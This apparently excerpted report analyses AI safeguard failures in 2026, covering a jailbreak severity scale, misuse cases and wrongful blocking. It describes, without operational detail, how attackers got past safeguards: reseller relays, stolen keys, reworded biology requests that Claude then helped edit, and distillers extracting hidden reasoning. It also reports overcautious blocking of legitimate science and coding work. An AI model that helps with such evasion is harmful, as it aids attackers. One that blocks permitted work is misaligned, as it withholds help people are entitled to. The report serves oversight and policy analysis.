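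Availability calculations for such arrangements assume that the platforms fail independently. If each of three platforms were unavailable 0.1% of the time for unrelated reasons, all three would be down together for about 0.03 seconds a year. In June, Fable 5 was unavailable on every platform for more than 18 days, because the order applied to the model wherever it was sold, regardless of whether AWS, Google or Anthropic operated the machines.

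Only a different model could replace Claude Fable 5. GitHub (2026) told Copilot customers on June 12 that Claude Opus 4.8 and the other Claude models still worked. A firm that had already tested its software with Opus 4.8 could switch that evening, with somewhat worse results. Using another developer's model would also have protected the firm against an order covering everything Anthropic sells.

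Either plan might fail against a broader order. An administration official told Axios that any model at or above the level of Mythos would have to go through the government, and one person familiar with the matter called this a "de-facto licensing regime". According to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*, the government also required a preview of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models before their wider release in July.

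### A scale for the severity of jailbreaks

The dispute escalated partly because the two sides had no common measure of how serious a jailbreak is. In early July, Anthropic published a draft of such a measure, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The scale scores each jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
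|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Public tools or other models can already do it | It produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or kinds of attack it works on | It works on a single flaw | It works on many different tasks |
| Ease of weaponisation | How much effort turns the known technique into an attack | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
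| Discoverability | How easily an attacker could obtain the technique | It took months of specialist work and the finder kept it secret | It is public or very easy to find |

The assessor adds the four scores and converts the total into a level: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes two of Anthropic's examples. One, rated CJS-4, is a publicly shared prompt that turns off a model's safety behaviour across many kinds of attack. The other, rated CJS-0, is a database attack copied from common tutorials.

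An assessor can raise the calculated level, but nobody can lower it. Reasons to raise it include that the jailbreak has revealed a serious new flaw in widely used software, that no repair is likely soon, or that an attacker could combine it with another weakness. The rule prevents a developer from explaining away an embarrassing result, but the developer can still choose low scores when calculating the level.

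Capability gain has far more influence than the other axes. If it is zero, the assessor stops and records CJS-0, however broad, easy or well known the technique is. If Anthropic is right that several weaker models could find the same flaws and produce the same demonstration, the bypass that led to the model's withdrawal would probably rate CJS-0. An assessor who thought Fable 5 gave attackers even a slight advantage would also have to count the other three axes, and a simple technique could score highly on two of them.

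### How the baseline changes the answer

Capability gain depends on what attackers can already do at the time of the assessment. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found it then, before any other tool could, the capability gain would have been large. Today every scanner detects it, so a jailbreak that produced the same output would score zero and rate CJS-0.

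Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) notes that Anthropic modelled the CJS scale on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rank software flaws. A CVSS base score describes lasting properties of a flaw, but a CJS rating, like Anthropic's categories of cybersecurity request, can change when a competitor releases a better model. The rating is therefore hard to interpret without its date and a list of the tools the assessor used for comparison.

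As every developer's models improve, the baseline used in this method rises, and a jailbreak that would once have caused alarm eventually counts as adding nothing. Each rating could be correct while the total help available to attackers kept growing. A government concerned with that total would reach different conclusions from a developer that measures only what its own model adds.

CNAS proposed four similar axes, which it calls universality, depth, unlocks and diffusion. The main addition is depth, which records whether a jailbreak works for a single message, a longer conversation or an extended task that the model carries out alone. This would distinguish a bypass that obtains one answer from one that gives an attacker control of a long operation, a difference that Anthropic's scale captures only indirectly.

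Anthropic still calls its published scale for rating jailbreaks an early draft, though it has already applied the scale to Fable 5 and 5.1. Amazon, Microsoft and Google helped with the draft, but none of them appears to have announced that it uses the scale. OpenAI used its own criteria when it described the testing of GPT-6 Astra in September.

By then, Fable's safeguards also allowed more. Once Fable 5.1 went on sale on September 1, any customer could get, by asking openly, much of what Amazon's researchers had needed a bypass to obtain less than three months earlier.

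The case provides no estimate of how often Fable 5's safeguards failed. People learned of this bypass because one well-equipped company searched for a weakness and reported it to the government. Nobody has published how many others tried to bypass the safeguards during those three days in June, how many succeeded, or how many of the successful ones kept their method secret.

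## Reports of misuse and of wrongly blocked work

In ordinary use, safeguards can fail by letting a model help an attacker or by blocking a harmless request. The public learns of these failures mostly when developers choose to describe misuse they caught or frustrated customers complain about blocks. These reports can't be used to calculate a failure rate, but they show fairly clearly how attackers get access to models and who loses most from the blocks.

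### AI-assisted attacks since September 2026

On November 24, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had observed "a marked rise" in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September. NCSC officials quoted in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) said attackers combine "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" with software that security testers use to let a model run an attack step by step.

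An attacker who runs an open model privately is not subject to a developer's classifiers or account checks. One who buys access from a reseller uses a closed model through someone else's account. News reports of the NCSC's statement don't include the number of incidents or the share that involved each kind of access. The rise is therefore not evidence that the safeguards on Claude Fable or GPT-6 Astra are failing, and some of it may come from attackers who avoid those models.

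Eric Loui of the security company CrowdStrike said the safeguards on older open models are "easy to overcome". An attacker who gets a refusal can start a new session. CrowdStrike is tracking dozens of groups that increasingly leave decisions to AI agents. In one attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina, the attacker named the target and asked an AI agent for a way in. Within 90 minutes, the agent had found and exploited a flaw in how the organisation's software handled database queries.

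The NCSC also said that none of the weaknesses were new and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports the agency's view that the attackers' tools add speed, persistence and low cost, but no capability that a typical attacker lacks. This conflicts somewhat with how developers rate danger. Anthropic's scale for jailbreaks gives the lowest rating to those that yield only what public tools can already do, yet the NCSC is describing real damage from familiar attacks that have become cheap to repeat.

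Officials had sounded less certain three weeks earlier. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that experts had not yet seen a rise in exploitation to match the surge in newly discovered flaws. Both statements can be true if attackers were mostly using old flaws. Security companies also disagree about the scale of the problem. *Security companies are turning away would-be clients* (Kobie, 2026) reported that some lacked the capacity to take on new clients, while others said this did not match their experience.

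### Misuse that Anthropic detected

The most detailed public record of misuse is Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The attackers used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found no misuse of Fable or Mythos except one case of distillation.

That is encouraging, but Fable 5 was on sale for only about 65 days of those nine months. Anthropic can also report only the misuse it noticed, and an attacker with a good jailbreak and a believable account is the hardest to notice. The company chose the cases because they were notable and new, so they don't represent typical misuse.

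Less protected models were enough for serious attacks. A group that Anthropic links to Russian espionage had AI agents test whether security products detected its malware and rebuild it until it went undetected. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Fable's stricter classifiers could not have prevented these attacks, because the group was using other Claude models.

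The biology cases are a better test of the classifiers. In May 2026, a classifier blocked every request for help with a grant application for research to make chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, spread more easily and evade the immune system. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator of the platform behind them returned within days. Claude later helped edit a write-up of results from the same research. The write-up now described the changes to the virus mainly as a loss of function.

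In this case, the classifier stopped the plainly worded request, but Claude still gave editorial help once the wording had changed. That supports a narrower conclusion than Anthropic's, which is that its classifiers "robustly guard" the subjects they are designed to restrict. In another case, a researcher working on bird flu exchanged thousands of messages with Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, two of Anthropic's weakest models. Anthropic attributes the choice of weaker models to the classifiers on its stronger ones, and judges that the researcher got mostly clerical help.

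### How resale and stolen keys defeat checks on customers

Vetting, account histories and bans all depend on each account belonging to one known customer. A reseller opens many accounts under false identities, often with stolen payment cards, and passes other people's requests through them. When the developer bans one account, the reseller moves its customers to another.

| Method | What the developer can observe | Controls that it weakens |
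|---|---|---|
| Stolen key | Requests from an established customer | Vetting, account history |
| Reseller's relay | One account with a mixture of unrelated work | Regional blocks, account history, bans |
| Thousands of fake accounts | Many small customers | Limits on use per account |
| Forwarding by another AI company | Requests from an intermediary | Any check on the person who typed the prompt |

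One relay that Anthropic found served more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. In about an hour, one of them used Opus 5 to draft an entire grant application for research on the family of viruses that includes smallpox. The classifiers allowed it because the project aimed to weaken the virus. Because the customers shared an account, an analyst checking that customer's history for warning signs would have found the other customers' work mixed in with it.

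The platform in the chikungunya case served dozens of life scientists from regions where Anthropic does not sell Claude. It sent their traffic through the United States and used a service with zero data retention to hide its content. After Anthropic's bans, the platform's users still reached Claude through partners with the same arrangement.

The platform's developer also built software that used another company's more permissive model for requests Claude would refuse. Claude wrote much of the code because the developer described it as a fix for excessive refusals. Honest customers on Amazon Bedrock have to write similar software to handle mistaken blocks, so the code alone would not have revealed its purpose.

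A thief with a stolen AI key doesn't need a false identity. One member of a loose criminal group downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for passwords and keys that programmers had left inside. The group also stole companies' AI keys from their software suppliers, so a company could lose its key without making a mistake itself. One thief used a stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Help Net Security explains that requests made with a stolen key look ordinary when viewed individually.

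Some misuse would get past even a well-informed check of each message. A Chinese app studio, also using resellers, ran more than 4,700 Claude personas on dating apps it advertised as fully human. At least 25,000 people talked to them in two weeks. The studio's instructions to Claude read like those of an ordinary role-play app, and no single exchange showed that the other person was being deceived for money.

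### Copying Claude's answers to train rival models

Distillation requires far more access than most cyberattacks do. Between February and September, Anthropic disrupted campaigns that it attributes to seven Chinese AI companies. It gives totals for five of them over different periods, so the last column shows daily averages.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
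| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | At least 1.6 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million | At least 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | About 860,000 |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | About 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | About 20,000 |

Spreading requests over many accounts makes each account look ordinary. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign made nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly 850 per account, which is a volume a busy programming agent might also produce. Moonshot sent almost 300,000 requests in ten days through 5,380 accounts, or fewer than six a day from each. A rate limit low enough to stop Moonshot's requests would also block nearly every real customer, so Anthropic looks for links between accounts and tries to trace them to one organisation.

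The companies mainly wanted Claude's reasoning, the working notes it produces before an answer. Anthropic withholds the full notes and returns a summary with a coded reference, which lets Claude pick up its reasoning later in the conversation. Moonshot and DeepSeek saved these references, opened new sessions and got Claude to turn them back into full notes. Starting with Fable 5.1, Anthropic has stopped new API accounts from altering earlier parts of a conversation, a common way to make Claude reveal its reasoning.

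Anthropic also says that Moonshot and DeepSeek forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude and presented Claude's answers as their own models'. Those customers could not have known whose safeguards applied or who was receiving their data. The forwarding could also affect Moonshot's checks on companies that host Kimi, which compare their answers with those from Moonshot's own service. The November 2025 results predate the forwarding Anthropic describes, but a later check could find a difference because Claude had written some of Moonshot's answers.

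Distillation matters for safety because a model trained on Claude's answers does not inherit Claude's safeguards. Anthropic says its research found that such a model can gain dangerous abilities even from answers that have little to do with biology or hacking, but it gives no figures for this. The companies it accuses of distillation are its competitors, and outsiders would need Anthropic's logs to check the accusations.

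The one case involving Fable is the best evidence from real use that its safeguards deter people. Zhipu tried to copy Fable's cybersecurity abilities and gave up on Fable when the safeguards degraded the results. Its staff then continued the effort with Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model because they thought their safeguards were weaker.

### What the 5% figure covers

When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it reported that fallbacks occurred in less than 5% of sessions. This is still the best-known measure of how often safeguards interrupt people. Anthropic called the figure "early data" and published it on the day Fable 5 went on sale, so it must describe use before the general release. It also predates the stricter cybersecurity classifier that Anthropic introduced in July.

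A rate per session can't be compared with a rate per request. If each session contains 20 requests and each request has the same independent chance of triggering a fallback, a rate of 5% per session corresponds to about 0.26% per request. Two developers whose services interrupt people equally often could therefore publish rates of 5% and 0.26%.

An average over all customers also hides large differences between subjects. In Vals AI's test, Fable 5's classifiers must have blocked more than a third of the graduate-level science questions, although these were exam questions and not attempts at misuse. A chemist could often meet blocks in a service where more than 95% of sessions had none. Tech Jacks Solutions raised the same concern about software teams, whose work often involves system configuration, and noted in June that nobody had independently measured the false positives these teams encounter.

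### The August update for biology

Anthropic retrained its biology classifier on rewritten rules in August, which cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's own testing across its products. The change mainly benefited people with everyday health or school questions, and it let doctors and nurses get more help with clinical tasks.

The 85% figure covers all biology fallbacks, including justified ones, so it doesn't directly measure how many mistakes Anthropic removed. It also doesn't measure whether the classifier misses more harmful requests. Anthropic checked that the new version would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, which is reassuring but doesn't measure how often it fails to trigger.

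Professional biologists gained much less. Fable 5 still redirected their dual-use questions to Opus 5, and Anthropic acknowledged that the model was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. Biology fallbacks can drop by 85% without helping these researchers. Suppose, hypothetically, that 900 of every 1,000 fallbacks come from everyday questions and 100 from professional research. If the update removes 850 of the everyday fallbacks and none of the others, the total falls by 85%, but the researchers' questions still fall back as often as before.

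Two of Anthropic's misuse cases show why it loosened its restrictions on one group of questions so much more than on the other. In both, researchers in state-supported programmes used Claude to study or redesign toxins, mostly with medical aims. The classifier let most of this work through because it is meant to keep novices from making known biological weapons, and these researchers were experts working on new compounds. Anthropic concluded that only programmes for trusted users can offer such abilities safely.

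### Complaints, and what is known about newer models

There are few public reports of wrongly blocked work apart from the complaints about coding and basic biology that followed Fable 5's return in July. Some of the firmest evidence of frustration among scientists comes from the illicit platform in the chikungunya case, whose developer built the automatic switch to other models because academic customers disliked Claude's blocks. Anthropic promises security workers who join its verification programme "fewer interruptions from our cyber safeguards", which is an indirect sign that they are frustrated too.

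Complaints are a poor guide to how often safeguards wrongly block work. People whose work goes smoothly seldom post about it, which makes blocking look more common than it is. But some blocked customers switch to another model without complaining, and others may not realise that a weaker model answered them, which makes blocking look less common than it is.

No comparable fallback rate seems to be public for Fable 5.2. OpenAI predicted that Astra's safeguards would cause "more friction than we ultimately intend" at launch, and warned that they might slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including long tasks and work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. It did not estimate how often this would happen. The nearest figure comes from SecureBio's test, in which Astra failed to answer 4.7% of harmless biology requests. SecureBio chose those requests, so customers' rates could be quite different.

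### Figures that would allow a fair comparison

Comparing wrongful blocking across models would require each developer to publish the number of requests and blocks for the same period, broken down by subject and platform. Reviewers would also have to check a random sample of blocked requests to see how many were harmless. If 90 of 100 sampled cybersecurity requests were harmless, customers would learn that most cybersecurity blocks were probably mistaken, which a rate per session doesn't show. Separate figures for verified biologists and security workers would show how often these groups are blocked, which an average across all users can hide.

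Missed misuse is harder to count because it is rare. If five in a million allowed requests are harmful, a random sample of 10,000 will probably contain none. Reviewers would get a better estimate by sampling suspicious traffic more heavily and correcting for the oversampling.

Developers could also estimate how many abusive accounts they miss by comparing two ways of finding them. Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber-related violations between March 2025 and March 2026, found through automated safeguards and human investigations. Suppose that in a similar study, automation finds 500 accounts, investigators working separately find 200, and 100 are on both lists. Automation finds half of the accounts that investigators found, so it probably finds about half of all abusive accounts, which would make the total about 1,000. The two methods together find 600, leaving about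 400 undetected.

That estimate would probably be too low, because both methods easily find clumsy attackers and miss skilled ones. Even so, it would give a rough minimum for a number the public now has no estimate of. Publishing it would reveal little about what the classifiers detect, so the usual security reason for withholding details would hardly apply.
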